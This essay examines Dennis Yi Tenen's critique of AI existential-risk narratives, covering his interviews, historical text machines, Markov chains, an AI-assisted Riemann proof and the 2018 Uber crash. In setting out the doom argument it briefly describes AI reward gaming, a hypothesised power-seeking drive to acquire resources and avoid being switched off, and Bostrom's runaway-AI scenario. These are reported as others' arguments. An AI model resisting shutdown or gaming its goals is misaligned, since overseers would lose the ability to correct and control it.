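# Dennis Yi Tenen's critique of AI doom and existential-risk narratives

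## Who Tenen is and what he has said about AI doom

Dennis Yi Tenen is an associate professor of English at Columbia University and a former Microsoft engineer. He studies the tools that people use to produce text, from dictionaries to chatbots. He thinks people do better to see AI as an ordinary human-made technology than as a new kind of mind or actor. This puts him at odds with those who believe that advanced AI could wipe out humanity or take control of its future, a prospect often called "AI doom". He seems never to have argued the point with them at length. His comments on it appear in a few passages of a short book and in a handful of interviews, where the subject usually came up while he was talking about something else.

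### Career and books

Tenen told Publishers Weekly that he got his start with computers during the desktop-publishing boom of the early 1990s, when he took a job at a small Michigan press that published books for cardiologists. He left college with a degree in comparative literature, and Microsoft hired him to make websites. According to his own biography page, he worked in the company's Windows group, and his code runs on millions of personal computers. He also has a Harvard doctorate in comparative literature and was a fellow at the Berkman Center for Internet and Society. He now co-directs the Narrative Intelligence Lab at Columbia.

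Tenen's two published books both began with questions about software he used. He recalled in the Harvard Gazette's *How I learned to stop worrying and love AI* that he was writing in Microsoft Word when he realised he did not really understand how text on a computer works. That led him to write *Plain Text: The Poetics of Computation* (2017). Some years later, Gmail began to finish people's sentences, and he wanted to know how. He traced the answer through several centuries of devices for generating text in *Literary Theory for Robots: How Computers Learned to Write*, which Norton published in February 2024. The book is for general readers and has fewer than 160 pages. It ends near the origins of today's language models, programs that can generate text because developers train them on large amounts of it to predict what comes next. A third book, *Author Function*, is under contract with the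 University of Chicago Press.

A habit from Tenen's years as an engineer explains much of his later position. He told Tsering Dolka Gurung in 2025 that when he takes apart a toaster, he asks how somebody made it, and that he asks the same about a book. If we ask this about a chatbot, we find that a very large number of people made it.

### The alarm of 2023

*Literary Theory for Robots* came out less than a year after two public appeals brought human extinction into mainstream discussion of AI. In this debate, an existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. Existential-risk advocates argue that advanced AI poses such a risk and that preventing it should be a priority. Their chief worry is superintelligence, a possible AI system that outperforms the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's slightly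 stricter definition, quoted in Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), requires the machine to outperform people by a wide margin in "virtually all domains of interest".

In its simplest form, their case starts from the possibility that companies will build a superintelligence, perhaps by using AI systems to improve AI systems. Its goal may differ from the one its developers intended, as already happens on a small scale. In an example from Brookings, a program trained to collect points in a computer race learned to go round in circles collecting them instead of heading for the finish. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and harder to achieve after being switched off, so a goal-directed system may tend to acquire resources and avoid interference, a hypothesised tendency called power-seeking. If the system is also much more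 capable than the people trying to stop it, they may fail. *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of such arguments by the philosophers Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, describes the conclusion as following "under certain assumptions", and most of the dispute is about those assumptions.

No step in that chain requires the machine to be alive. Brookings says that AI systems, even superintelligent ones, are tools with no purposes of their own. It still sees a danger in giving a very powerful tool a badly specified task, though it ranks other AI harms as more urgent. This matters for Tenen's critique because much of it targets the idea that AI is some sort of creature.

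The first of the two appeals was the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all AI laboratories to stop, for at least six months, training any system more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. It also asked whether humanity should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". More than 27,000 people had signed the letter by early May.

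The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement on 30 May. The statement begins, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority," and places that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, as well as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

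Tenen objects to phrases like "nonhuman minds." The extinction statement contains no such phrase, so a person could sign it and still agree with everything he has written about metaphor.

### His statements, 2023 to 2026

Four months after the extinction statement, Tenen discussed AI as a guest of the writer Douglas Rushkoff on the Team Human podcast episode *Dennis Yi Tenen* (2023). A blog post, *Team Human interview with Dennis Yi Tenen*, quotes passages from its author's speech-recognition transcript, so the wording may not be exact. In one passage, Tenen says that thousands of people worked for centuries to make words easy to look up, yet nobody opens a dictionary and thinks the book is clever. He suggests that people are prone to make that mistake with AI. In another passage, he says, "Whatever goes by the name of A.I. is really a type of labor." These passages already contain the central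 idea of his later position, but they do not discuss extinction.

In November 2023, the book trade magazine Publishers Weekly ran a short interview with Tenen ahead of publication. Asked how much of a threat chatbots are to professional writers, he answered, "I don't see them as a threat." His reason was that writers have always used technology and have worried about "smart" tools since the fifteenth century. Quoted without the question, his answer could be mistaken for a judgment on AI risk in general.

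The book itself is Tenen's most considered statement, and Time printed an excerpt from it on 8 February 2024. In it he warns readers off "existential questions", such as whether machines really think or understand and whether they will become sentient. These are quite different from questions about existential risk. He says they are impossible to answer as people ask them, because the categories of consciousness derive from human experience. He would rather ask how machines think, how people think with them, and how that changes the meaning of thinking. This is a sensible way to escape a stale argument about definitions, but people who warn of existential risk can set the same questions aside without weakening their case, which depends on what a system can do and what goal it pursues.

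Tenen writes playfully, so short quotations from the book can mislead. The excerpt opens with "Computers love to read". Steve Donoghue, in Open Letters Review's *Literary Theory for Robots by Dennis Yi Tenen*, called this a lie because computers neither love nor read, which Tenen plainly knows. Elsewhere in the book, in a passage that even Donoghue found thought-provoking, Tenen writes that if AI is intelligent, "it is intelligent in the way of a collective".

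Tenen's book contains a concession that his interviews lack, which Jennifer Szalai quotes in her February 2024 New York Times review, *How robots learned to write so well*. She summarizes Tenen as arguing that both the utopians who expect robots to save humanity and the doomsayers who expect robots to destroy it are wrong. The passage she quotes is less dismissive. "Individual AIs do pose real danger," he writes, and he traces the danger to an ability "to aggregate power in the pursuit of a goal". This is very close to what existential-risk advocates mean by power-seeking, and it is the closest Tenen has come to their argument. His agreement is only partial, and he puts more weight on the failure to hold technology makers responsible for what they do.

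His best-known line dates from the next month, when the Harvard Gazette asked him why the history of AI is worth understanding. "Partly it's just so we can be less anxious," he replied. He said that anxiety has always arisen where creativity meets new technology, and that today's anxiety often sounds like a theological problem. "But really," he said, "technology will neither save us nor destroy us." He added that the present is a continuation of a long history.

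Tenen denies in that sentence both that technology will save people and that it will ruin them, so he isn't promoting the industry. The claim is also very general, because he said "technology" rather than "AI". The only support he gave is that people were anxious before and are still here. Nuclear weapons are a technology too, and few people would be reassured if someone said the same about them. Whether history supports his claim more strongly than this depends on the cases he draws from it.

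Others have put Tenen's view more strongly, or at least more memorably, than he has. According to the notes for a March 2024 podcast, The Point Blank Show's *Dennis Yi Tenen on his book Literary Theory of Robots* (2024), he believes that AI is "neither Jesus nor a Terminator-like force", provided that its makers and users act responsibly. The quoted wording is the programme's.

The clearest example of the difference between Tenen's own statements and how others present them is Eve Glasberg's interview with him, *Don’t Worry, AI Isn’t Taking Over the World* (2024), which Columbia's news office published on 9 April 2024. The headline and the phrase "magical genie" are Columbia's. Glasberg's introduction says that Tenen does not want people to mistake machine intelligence for such a genie, capable of acting by itself. When she asked whether the worry about AI taking over the world was excessive,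 he did not say yes. He said that people often use "AI" as a synonym for technology in general, and he rephrased the question as whether he worried about technology taking over the world. "Not really and all the time," he answered, explaining that humans have lived with technology for millennia and that it "constantly poses challenges to our well-being".

The headline includes "not really" but omits "all the time". Tenen's rewording also changed the subject from the particular technology Glasberg had asked about to technology in general. A person can be calm about technology in general because of those millennia and still worry about one technology that might not behave like the rest.

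Tenen does expect AI to play a larger role in people's lives. In his next answer, he said that people have long been growing closer to their sources of information, from the distant archive to the encyclopedia at home to the phone in the hand. He thought the next step might be to join information systems biologically with the human body.

Tenen made his most direct remark about existential risk more than a year later, in Gurung's interview for Public Seminar, a journal at The New School in New York, on 12 June 2025. Gurung asked what drew him to the history of AI, and offered anger or frustration as possible answers. "I am frustrated with people assigning AI agency," Tenen said. Something with agency can act, so actions and their consequences can be attributed to it. Tenen continued that teams of humans construct AI, and that "rather than an existential threat," it is "the result of a long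 history of collective human labor". Gurung had not mentioned extinction, so Tenen's decision to bring it up suggests that he sees his account of AI as a reply to that fear.

Tenen's reply is incomplete. Collective labour, his name for the combined work of writers, scholars, engineers and data workers that an AI system embodies, explains where AI came from, but whether AI is a threat depends on what it may do. Something made by collective labour can still be dangerous. Thousands of people built the atomic bomb, and the extinction statement had named nuclear war as its comparison. To conclude that AI is safe, Tenen would need a further premise, such as that people can always control what they make. He does not supply one in the interview, where the remark takes up a single sentence.

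Later in the same conversation, Gurung asked Tenen about a prediction she attributed to Bill Gates, that AI would completely replace humans within ten years. Both treated it as a forecast about work, though it could have led to a discussion of loss of control. Tenen pointed out that the working day had already shrunk from twelve hours to eight, and said that people would not run out of things to do, with hunger and the environment to deal with.

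Since then he has spoken mostly about writing. At Harvard in September 2025, under the title *Narrative Intelligence*, he presented new research that has language models talk to one another to study how they persuade. At Iowa State University in April 2026, according to CEAH, the university centre that hosted him, he traced generative AI to the way publishers and studios organised creative work in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. The latest remark is in David J. Craig's August 2026 article for Columbia's alumni magazine, *Chatbots Have Entered the Classroom. What Happens Next?*. Tenen had taught a course in which students coaxed chatbots into rewriting stodgy academic prose in the students' own style, often over dozens of attempts. He said the aim was to show that chatbots can improve writing, "but that it's not easy". None of this concerns doom, so his last direct comment on existential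 risk appears to be the one from June 2025.

In the four print interviews of 2023 to 2025 and the Time excerpt, Tenen names no existential-risk advocate and does not discuss superintelligence. His examples are mostly programs that complete, check, filter or summarise text, though they also include a weather model and a driverless car. They do not include AI agents, which are systems built on language models that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps. He told Gurung that AI is "an interface to the library archive on which it was trained". That describes a chatbot answering a question fairly well, but it applies less obviously to an agent carrying out a task.

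## Prophecy wheels, plot machines and the argument from history

Tenen bases his calm about AI on the history of older technology, mostly made of paper and wood. His book, as Szalai describes it, begins with a medieval prophecy wheel and ends with a Russian mathematician counting letters in a poem. He sees these older devices as ancestors of today's language models because they too produced text or answers by following rules. If he is right, the alarm about AI also has a longer history than it seems to have.

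### Three machines for producing answers

The zairajah was a divination chart that the North African historian Ibn Khaldun described in his *Muqaddimah* of 1377. A large circle enclosed smaller ones for the heavenly spheres, the elements and the branches of knowledge, with letters and numbers along lines that ran to the centre. The user wrote out a question, split it into single letters and mixed in letters from the chart, chosen partly by the position of the stars. The user then did a long calculation to pick out letters one at a time, and these spelled an answer in rhyming verse.

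Ibn Khaldun found the procedure ingenious but denied that it revealed anything hidden. He thought its admirers saw that an answer fit the wording of the question and wrongly concluded that it fit the facts, a warning that would also apply to chatbots.

Some three centuries later, around 1661, the Jesuit scholar Athanasius Kircher designed the Mathematical Organ, a chest of labelled strips for arithmetic and other learned tasks, including composing music and writing in cipher. The Pontifical Gregorian University's *Athanasius Kircher’s Organum mathematicum* explains how to multiply 360 by 7 with it. The user takes out the strips headed 3, 6 and 0, lays them side by side and reads the seventh row, which holds the products 21, 42 and 00. A diagonal line separates the tens from the units in each product. The user then only has to add single digits along the diagonals. From right to left, the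 sums are 0, 0 + 2 = 2, 4 + 1 = 5 and 2, so the answer is 2,520.

The poet Quirinus Kuhlmann, a younger contemporary of Kircher, objected that a person who uses such a machine learns nothing. He had a point. According to the Pontifical Gregorian University project, users learned how to work the chest but not mathematics. The project rejects a modern historian's view that Kircher meant the chest for teaching. Tenen's remarks to Gurung amount to a reply to Kuhlmann. He said he couldn't work out a square root by hand but could do it on his phone in a second, and that most of what he knows comes from books and other people. Plato complained that books give readers only the appearance of knowledge, but Tenen does not think that is a reason to ban them.

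In the 1930s the screenwriter Wycliffe Hill sold American writers a series of plot manuals called the Plot Genie, along with a paper wheel called the Plot Robot. According to Columbia University Libraries, the writer spun the wheel for a number and looked it up in a list of settings, then did the same for other elements, including characters, an obstacle to love, complications and a crisis. Hill promised a complete plot framework every five minutes. The blog post *Give that wheel a spin and write your bestseller* describes a modern attempt, in which the blogger still had to judge what belonged in the story. She or he accepted a predicament in which a "sacrifice to passion endangers life" but rejected every crisis on the list, unable to fit a religious war into what looked like a drawing-room comedy.

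Tenen told Gurung that the link between divination devices and writing aids of this kind is a real lineage and "not just an analogy". He added that when researchers first tried to automate text, in the late 1950s and early 1960s, they began by putting the paper machines into code. The evidence for the older part of this lineage is rather thin. Columbia University Libraries' *Case 3* says that the plot machines drew on a long tradition, which includes the wheels that Ramon Llull devised in 1305 to combine concepts into theological claims, such as "Goodness is as great as eternity". But the only specific connection it offers is the mathematician Martin Gardner's comparison of Llull's wheels with *Plotto*, a 1928 plot manual, and similar ideas can arise independently. The line from letter counting to language models is much easier to trace.

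### From vowels to words

That line starts in 1913 with Andrei Markov, a mathematician in St Petersburg. *First Links in the Markov Chain* (Hayes, 2013) describes the theological argument he was answering. Pavel Nekrasov, a mathematician who had trained at a seminary, believed that averages settle down over many trials only if the trials are independent. Crime statistics do settle down, so he concluded that the acts behind them must be independent, and therefore free. Markov thought this was bad mathematics. He proved that averages can also settle down when each event depends on the one before, and then looked for a real example.

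Markov chose Pushkin's verse novel *Eugene Onegin*. He counted 8,638 vowels and 11,362 consonants in its first 20,000 letters, so the probability that a random letter was a vowel was 8,638/20,000, or about 0.43. If neighbouring letters were independent, about 0.43 × 0.43 of the pairs, or 3,731, would be two vowels. He found 1,104. He also arrived at 3,827 pairs of consonants.

Dividing these counts gives the transition probabilities, the chances of each kind of letter given the letter before it. For instance, another vowel followed 1,104 of the 8,638 vowels, or 12.8%.

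| Previous letter | Next letter is a vowel | Next letter is a consonant |
|---|---|---|
| Vowel | 12.8% | 87.2% |
| Consonant | 66.3% | 33.7% |

Sabatini (2026), in *Markov reads Puškin, again*, repeated the analysis on a modern edition and got the same result as Markov, a ratio of 0.303. This ratio compares how much the share of vowels varies between passages with how much it would vary if the letters were independent. It equals (1 + *d*)/(1 − *d*), where *d* is the probability of a vowel after a vowel minus the probability of a vowel after a consonant, or 0.128 − 0.663 = −0.535. A ratio this far below 1 means that Pushkin's vowels are spread much more evenly than they would be by chance.

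Markov also looked two letters back, which gives a better prediction than looking back only one. According to the figures Sabatini quotes from Markov's paper, a consonant followed a single consonant about 34% of the time, but followed two consonants in a row only about 13% of the time.

In *Traces of the Mouth*, the media historian David Link asks why the letters behave like this, a question Markov did not ask. Link applied Markov's method to randomly selected words and concluded that Pushkin's style was not the cause. He attributes the pattern to the way a whole people forms its language, unconsciously and together, within the limits of what a mouth can pronounce. This fits Tenen's argument, because it means even this small table records something many people made.

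A program that writes needs a more detailed table, one that keeps all the letters distinct and counts what follows each short string of them. In an English translation of *Onegin*, Hayes found the string "eau" 27 times. A "t" came next in 18 cases, as in "beauty", and an "x" in four, as in "Bordeaux". A program that has just printed "eau" should therefore print "t" with probability 18/27, or two in three. If it does, it then drops the "e", looks up "aut" and chooses again. In the mid-twentieth century Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, used probabilities of this kind to compose imitation English. Sabatini sees this as the move from analysing text to generating it.

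The next change is to lengthen the string. With a memory of one letter, Hayes got gibberish. Three letters gave mostly pronounceable text, five gave almost entirely real words, and seven gave whole phrases from the poem. The program contains no list of words, but it produces them because the first letters of a word in its source text are usually followed by the rest of that word.

The same method works with whole words instead of letters. You count which words follow "my sorrow" and choose among those. But the tables soon become enormous. There are about eight billion possible strings of seven letters, and a vocabulary of 50,000 words has 2.5 billion possible pairs. Most longer sequences have never occurred anywhere, so there is nothing to count. Language models avoid this problem by using a neural network, a large mathematical function that developers adjust until it gives good probabilities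 for the next word or piece of a word, even after a passage that nobody has written before.

This last change is the largest. Hayes's program with a seven-letter memory worked by looking things up in Pushkin, but a language model cannot rely on looking things up when it is given a new passage.

### The argument from continuity

Tenen's argument from history has to be pieced together from scattered remarks. He told Gurung that nobody should be surprised if AI seems magical, "because it was always magical". He told the Harvard Gazette it was no accident that early efforts at machine conversation were often close to mysticism and religion, then remarked that today's unease still sounds theological. A passage of his book quoted in brettworks' *Resonant Thoughts* (2024) offers a reason for the unease: audiences who have learned to revere individual genius are startled or repelled when they glimpse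 the technique behind a work. In another passage, quoted in Shepherd Express' *Literary Theory for Robots*, he predicts that the present excitement "will subside" and that what remains will be "more modest and more significant".

The argument is roughly as follows. People have long found machines that produce text by rule magical or disturbing, but the feeling wore off as the machines became ordinary tools. AI is a later machine of the same kind, so the present alarm is probably the same feeling and will probably wear off too.

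Tenen's argument from history explains quite convincingly why a talking computer unsettles people, but it is a weak reason to think AI is safe. Some predictions about superintelligence do sound like the Last Judgment, but they can still be correct even if the fear behind them has an embarrassing origin.

The historical record also offers limited comfort. Ibn Khaldun and Kuhlmann complained that people would trust answers they had no reason to trust, or would get results without understanding them. Both complaints were fair, and neither came from a fear of magic. The zairajah, the chest and the wheel were harmless largely because nothing happened until a person read the result and acted on it. An AI agent can act on its own output, sometimes against its instructions, so a long run of harmless paper devices is poor evidence that it will be harmless too.

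Methods with a shared ancestry can also have different consequences. According to Hayes, methods close to Markov's help identify genes in DNA, and PageRank, the algorithm Google's founders devised to rank web pages, is based on a Markov chain with perhaps 40 billion pages as its states. Nobody could have predicted Google's effects from a table of Russian vowels. Tenen partly concedes this when he expects AI to prove "more significant" than the excitement suggests.

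One of Tenen's main comparisons is between AI and weather forecasting. When the Harvard Gazette asked him whether it is a problem to say that AI "learns" or "understands", he considered whether a weather model understands the weather. Perhaps it does in some metaphorical sense, he said, and text-generating AI is similar, a complicated piece of mathematics with great predictive power. Asked whether such AI understands, he answered, "In some ways perhaps, but mostly no."

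The comparison works well against loose talk about machine minds, because few people imagine a mind inside a weather model. It does little to answer fears about what AI might do, since a model can predict a hurricane correctly without understanding hurricanes. It also obscures the fact that a language model's output may be a computer program that somebody then runs, whereas a forecast doesn't change the weather.

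Tenen also compares AI to a library. He described it to Gurung as an interface to the archive on which it was trained. In his account, people once went to the library to converse with dead authors, then search engines took them to the right place in the archive more quickly, and AI speeds this up again. When AI summarises a topic, he said, it delivers a scientific consensus that long human collaboration produced. The comparison is harder to apply to topics on which there is no consensus.

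### A proof that was in no library

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It concerns the points at which a certain function equals zero, which determine how closely mathematicians can estimate the number of primes up to a given size. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI, Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that he released 17 million lines of Lean instead of a conventional paper. Lean is a programming language in which people write mathematics so precisely that a computer can check every step.

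This proof was not already in any library. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) had described an earlier attempt in August, when a staff member asked Claude to try the hypothesis. Claude failed, but made progress on a related problem. Williams quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who said in March that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two previously unconnected areas. If AI only gives people quicker access to what libraries already hold, it is hard to see how it could have helped so much.

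A defender of Tenen could answer that the proof is perhaps a new arrangement of old parts, as a Plot Robot story was. In the announcement that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge calls the argument a descendant of Stepanov's, an existing proof of a related result, and says he set out to combine two quite different ideas. His timeline begins with a result that OpenAI, a rival company, announced on 6 October. But every book is an arrangement of old letters. The difficulty is finding the right arrangement among an astronomical number of wrong ones, and the Plot Robot left that job to the writer.

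In this case Alpöge and Claude shared the job. Alpöge writes that he guided the work to the right setting and that Claude then "far outpaced" him. Claude suggested one crucial choice, the length of a chain of mathematical operations. Alpöge also writes that "Claude flew, and danced, and sparkled near that finish line", which is the kind of language that frustrates Tenen.

Other parts of the story fit Tenen's collective picture well. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (2026) that the result took months of extensive guidance from an exceptionally talented mathematician, and that current AI could not have managed it alone. The proof also relies on Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean that a community of contributors has built up to nearly two million lines,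 according to Lean's website. Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, added by a project that Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*.

People did much of the checking as well. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the day after its release (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proved Mathlib's statement and not an easier one, and several independent programs had checked the logic. Here too the human and machine shares are hard to separate. Sutherland notes that he ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming tool (*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

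Tenen can fairly say that "Claude" is shorthand for a vast amount of human work, but none of the people who did that work knew how to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Collective labour can produce a system that finds things none of its makers knew, so AI's human origin does not limit what it can do. This matters to the dispute about doom because existential-risk advocates fear a system more capable than its makers.

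Some of them had singled out this problem. Williams recalls that Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), imagines an AI that is asked to prove the hypothesis and turns the solar system into computing hardware to do it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known existential-risk advocates, called the proof the "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". In the longer version that Mowshowitz quotes, he argues that the methods behind it should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI. Williams allows that Yudkowsky may be right but suggests that this kind of ability may not extend far beyond fields like mathematics and coding.

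Claude's proof did not lead to the catastrophe Bostrom describes, but this supports Tenen only slightly. In Bostrom's story, a machine pursues a goal and nobody can stop it. Here, Alpöge was steering, and strangers could use Lean to check the result without trusting either him or Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities ran their checks on an inert copy of the proof, in case the original files contained malicious code. Few of the other tasks that people give to AI can be checked this well.

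## The phone, the content filter and the driverless car: agency, labour and corporate power

The credit for the Riemann proof may belong to Claude, to Alpöge or to the many people whose work they relied on, depending partly on how one tells the story. Tenen thinks the same habits of speech affect who gets blamed when technology does harm. His examples are a phone that finishes messages, a filter that removes offensive posts and a driverless car that kills somebody.

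### What the short version leaves out

In a passage from his book that Szalai quotes, Tenen writes that it is easier to say "The phone completes my messages" than to credit "the engineering team behind the autocompletion tool" and the dozen research papers behind its software. He calls the easier sentence a "cognitive-linguistic shortcut". People need such shortcuts every day, but someone who always uses them can forget that somebody decided how the tool would work.

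The long version isn't quite accurate either. The engineers built a program that picks words according to patterns in other people's writing, but they have never seen the message and didn't choose the word that appears on the screen. It makes sense to hold them responsible for how the tool generally behaves, but much less sense to say they wrote each suggestion.

Tenen told the Harvard Gazette that generative AI learned from its users' own words, and he hopes that knowing this will make them feel part of the project. "You have a voice," he said, and a role in shaping the process. This seems to overstate their influence. People whose writing ends up in a training set have contributed to the product, but they have no say in what a company does with it.

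Describing a content filter as if it acted alone leaves out the workers behind it. Facebook's filters shield users from offensive content, Tenen said in the same interview, but only because other people "sit there and watch horrible content all day", a point he credited to other scholars. In such systems, workers mark which posts break the rules, and developers adjust a program until its decisions match theirs. When the program later removes a new post, it applies a pattern derived from those workers' judgments. Leaving these workers out does more harm than leaving out an engineer, who loses a little credit. People who spent months watching violence may need counselling or better pay, and the public is unlikely to demand either if it believes that software did the job.

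Tenen also writes as if machines act on their own. In the book's opening, which Time printed, he writes that "literary computers" "flag offensive content on social networks", but he doesn't mention the people who trained them. Donoghue complained in Open Letters Review that the book routinely describes aeroplanes as thinking and dreaming. Tenen does warn readers that a machine thinks or understands "by analogy only", so he is hardly trying to fool them. But he can't avoid this habit even when writing about it, so his readers probably won't either.

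If a fully automatic car kills someone, Tenen told the Harvard Gazette, the cause might be negligence by the driver, the engineer or the company, or it might be the road. Saying only that the car did it "hides all sorts of political and social problems", he argued. He wants people to resolve those problems before they blame or praise technology.

In all three examples a device replaces a person as the subject of the sentence, and the listener loses track of somebody who matters. This is the basis of Tenen's general claim to Publishers Weekly: "We're talking about power, who is doing what to whom." He introduced it with the rather cryptic remark that agency "begins with the passive voice". One reading is that someone who hears "The poem was written last week" may notice that the poet is missing and ask for a name. "AI wrote the poem" sounds complete, so the listener has less reason to ask.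 On this reading, personification (speaking of a technology as if it thinks, wants or decides) would conceal people more effectively than the passive voice. Tenen's remedy is to take the metaphor apart and ask which "people, corporations, and state actors" are involved.

Tenen objects to "mystifying the technology by personifying and allegorizing it". The philosopher Wasserziehr makes a parallel argument more bluntly in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*: the more people humanise AI systems, the more easily their creators can dodge responsibility. Other critics of AI doom often complain that it distracts from harms already under way. Brookings comes close to this when it argues that more urgent problems should come first, especially while researchers are short of resources. Tenen doesn't make this complaint in any of his print interviews.

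If Tenen is right about mystification, people who fear extinction should tend to overlook the companies building AI. Some probably do, but the 2023 pause letter addressed its demand to the AI laboratories, so its signatories knew who was building the systems even though the letter referred to "nonhuman minds".

### The crash in Tempe

Tenen did not name a particular crash, but one in Tempe, Arizona, fits his description closely, and investigators have documented it unusually well. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to the ride-hailing company Uber killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road there. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the road and take over if necessary.

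*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the investigation report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), states that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was travelling at 45 miles per hour, fast enough to cover about 110 metres in that time. According to Fortune (2019), the software first classified her as a vehicle, then reclassified her several times and never predicted that she would cross the car's path. Its design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", and Herzberg was crossing outside a crosswalk.

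When the system determined that a crash was imminent, avoiding it would have taken more braking than Uber's design allowed. The design also ruled out emergency braking to soften the impact and left that to the operator. Video from inside the car shows Vasquez looking down towards her phone for a long time. She looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The car was still travelling at 39 miles per hour.

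The NTSB's findings bear on Tenen's list of suspects. The board gave the probable cause of the crash as the driver's failure to watch the road, because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But it also described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works, and Uber had not done enough to counter this.

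The engineers' part was the software, which they later improved. Uber told the NTSB that the new version would have identified Herzberg correctly and begun to brake more than four seconds before the original impact. The company played a larger part. It had deactivated the Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic emergency braking without fully replacing them. The NTSB judged that Uber's testing division had an "inadequate safety culture", with poor procedures for assessing risk, weak oversight of its operators and too few staff with a background in safety management.

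The road was dry and lit, and the board did not list it among the causes. It did list two parties Tenen had left out: Herzberg herself, who had drugs in her blood that can impair judgment, and the Arizona Department of Transportation, whose oversight of automated vehicle testing was insufficient. The department is the sort of "state actor" he had told Publishers Weekly to look for.

Tenen's method works well here, because saying only that the car killed Herzberg leaves out nearly everything useful in the investigation. But the NTSB's account also includes many statements about what the software did, such as that it detected Herzberg, tracked her and failed to classify her correctly. The investigators needed these statements to explain the crash, since nobody at Uber decided that evening that she was a vehicle. So an explanation should include the machine's behaviour, and active verbs are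 fine for describing it, but the explanation shouldn't stop there.

The board does not assign fault, and federal law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages. Prosecutors first charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, which carries at least a year in prison, according to the television station ABC15. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment instead, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, as the Associated Press reported in Newsday (2023). Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash. In March 2019 an Arizona county prosecutor announced that she had found no basis for criminal charges against the company, and it was never charged.

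The only person convicted of a crime was the operator sitting in the car. This supports Tenen's complaint that technology makers escape responsibility, and he would probably see it that way. It also suggests that better description alone won't hold them responsible, since the NTSB publicly detailed the company's failings and the company still wasn't convicted.

The crash also exposes an awkward point in Tenen's remedy. "Uber deactivated the emergency braking" is another shortcut, because particular employees did it. People still treat a company as an actor because it can sign contracts, pay damages and change its rules. But a company is as much a product of collective human labour as AI is, so human origins can't disqualify AI from having agency. A better reason to deny it agency is that nobody can fine a car or make a language model pay compensation, so blaming the machine gets the victim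 nothing.

Tenen compares AI to institutions. "It thinks like a state. It understands like a corporation," he writes in a passage that Donoghue quotes. States and corporations consist of people, but they regularly do things that hardly any of those people wanted, so someone who worries about losing control of AI could accept the comparison and be no less worried.

### Who gets the creative work

Vasquez was one of the workers whom the word "driverless" leaves out, but the purpose of the test was to build a car that would not need her. Tenen's attention to hidden labour raises the question of what happens to people when a machine takes over their work, and his critics are most persuasive on this question.

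Tenen acknowledges the losses that automation brings. In the Time excerpt, he writes that it once affected shoemakers and factory workers and now affects writers, professors, physicians and attorneys. Shepherd Express quotes his statement that "work that can be automated loses its economic value". But he also expects that, with the tedious tasks gone, "today's scribes and scholars can challenge themselves with more creative tasks".

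Shepherd Express called this "a bit glib" and asked who would pay those scholars a living wage. Szalai, who liked the book, similarly feared in the New York Times that an "ever-shrinking sliver" of people would get to do the challenging work while the rest of a once-flourishing ecosystem collapsed.

Tenen comes closest to a reply in the Harvard Gazette interview, where he was asked whether templates devalue human creativity. Two hundred years ago, he said, the only person in a small town who could read could charge the neighbours for reading aloud. Mass literacy ended that advantage but made everyone better off. He expects talented people to stay above the average, so if AI raises it, they will do better still.

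He gave Gurung a more recent example. When phones acquired good cameras, people thought professional photographers were finished. He said they "do very well today, just like before", although the job has changed and may now involve flying a drone or using sophisticated editing tools. He offered no figures. Today's photographers are also the ones who stayed in business, so we can tell little from their success about how many others left or never got started.

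Higher standards benefit people who can meet them, and people usually learn to do so in junior jobs, on the routine tasks that are easiest to automate. Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The lack of widespread displacement reported in the title supports Tenen, but the gap among the young is harder to fit with his optimism. The gap doesn't prove that AI caused it, but if beginners can't get hired, it is unclear where above-average talent will come from.

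Tenen is less cheerful in his last chapter than in his interviews. Samuels (2024), reviewing the book for *Discourse and Writing*, quotes Tenen's warning in that chapter that society should prepare for "writers" and "coders" who are "incapable of authoring a single line unassisted". This warning is about skill and doesn't address the critics' question about wages.

### "Don't do that"

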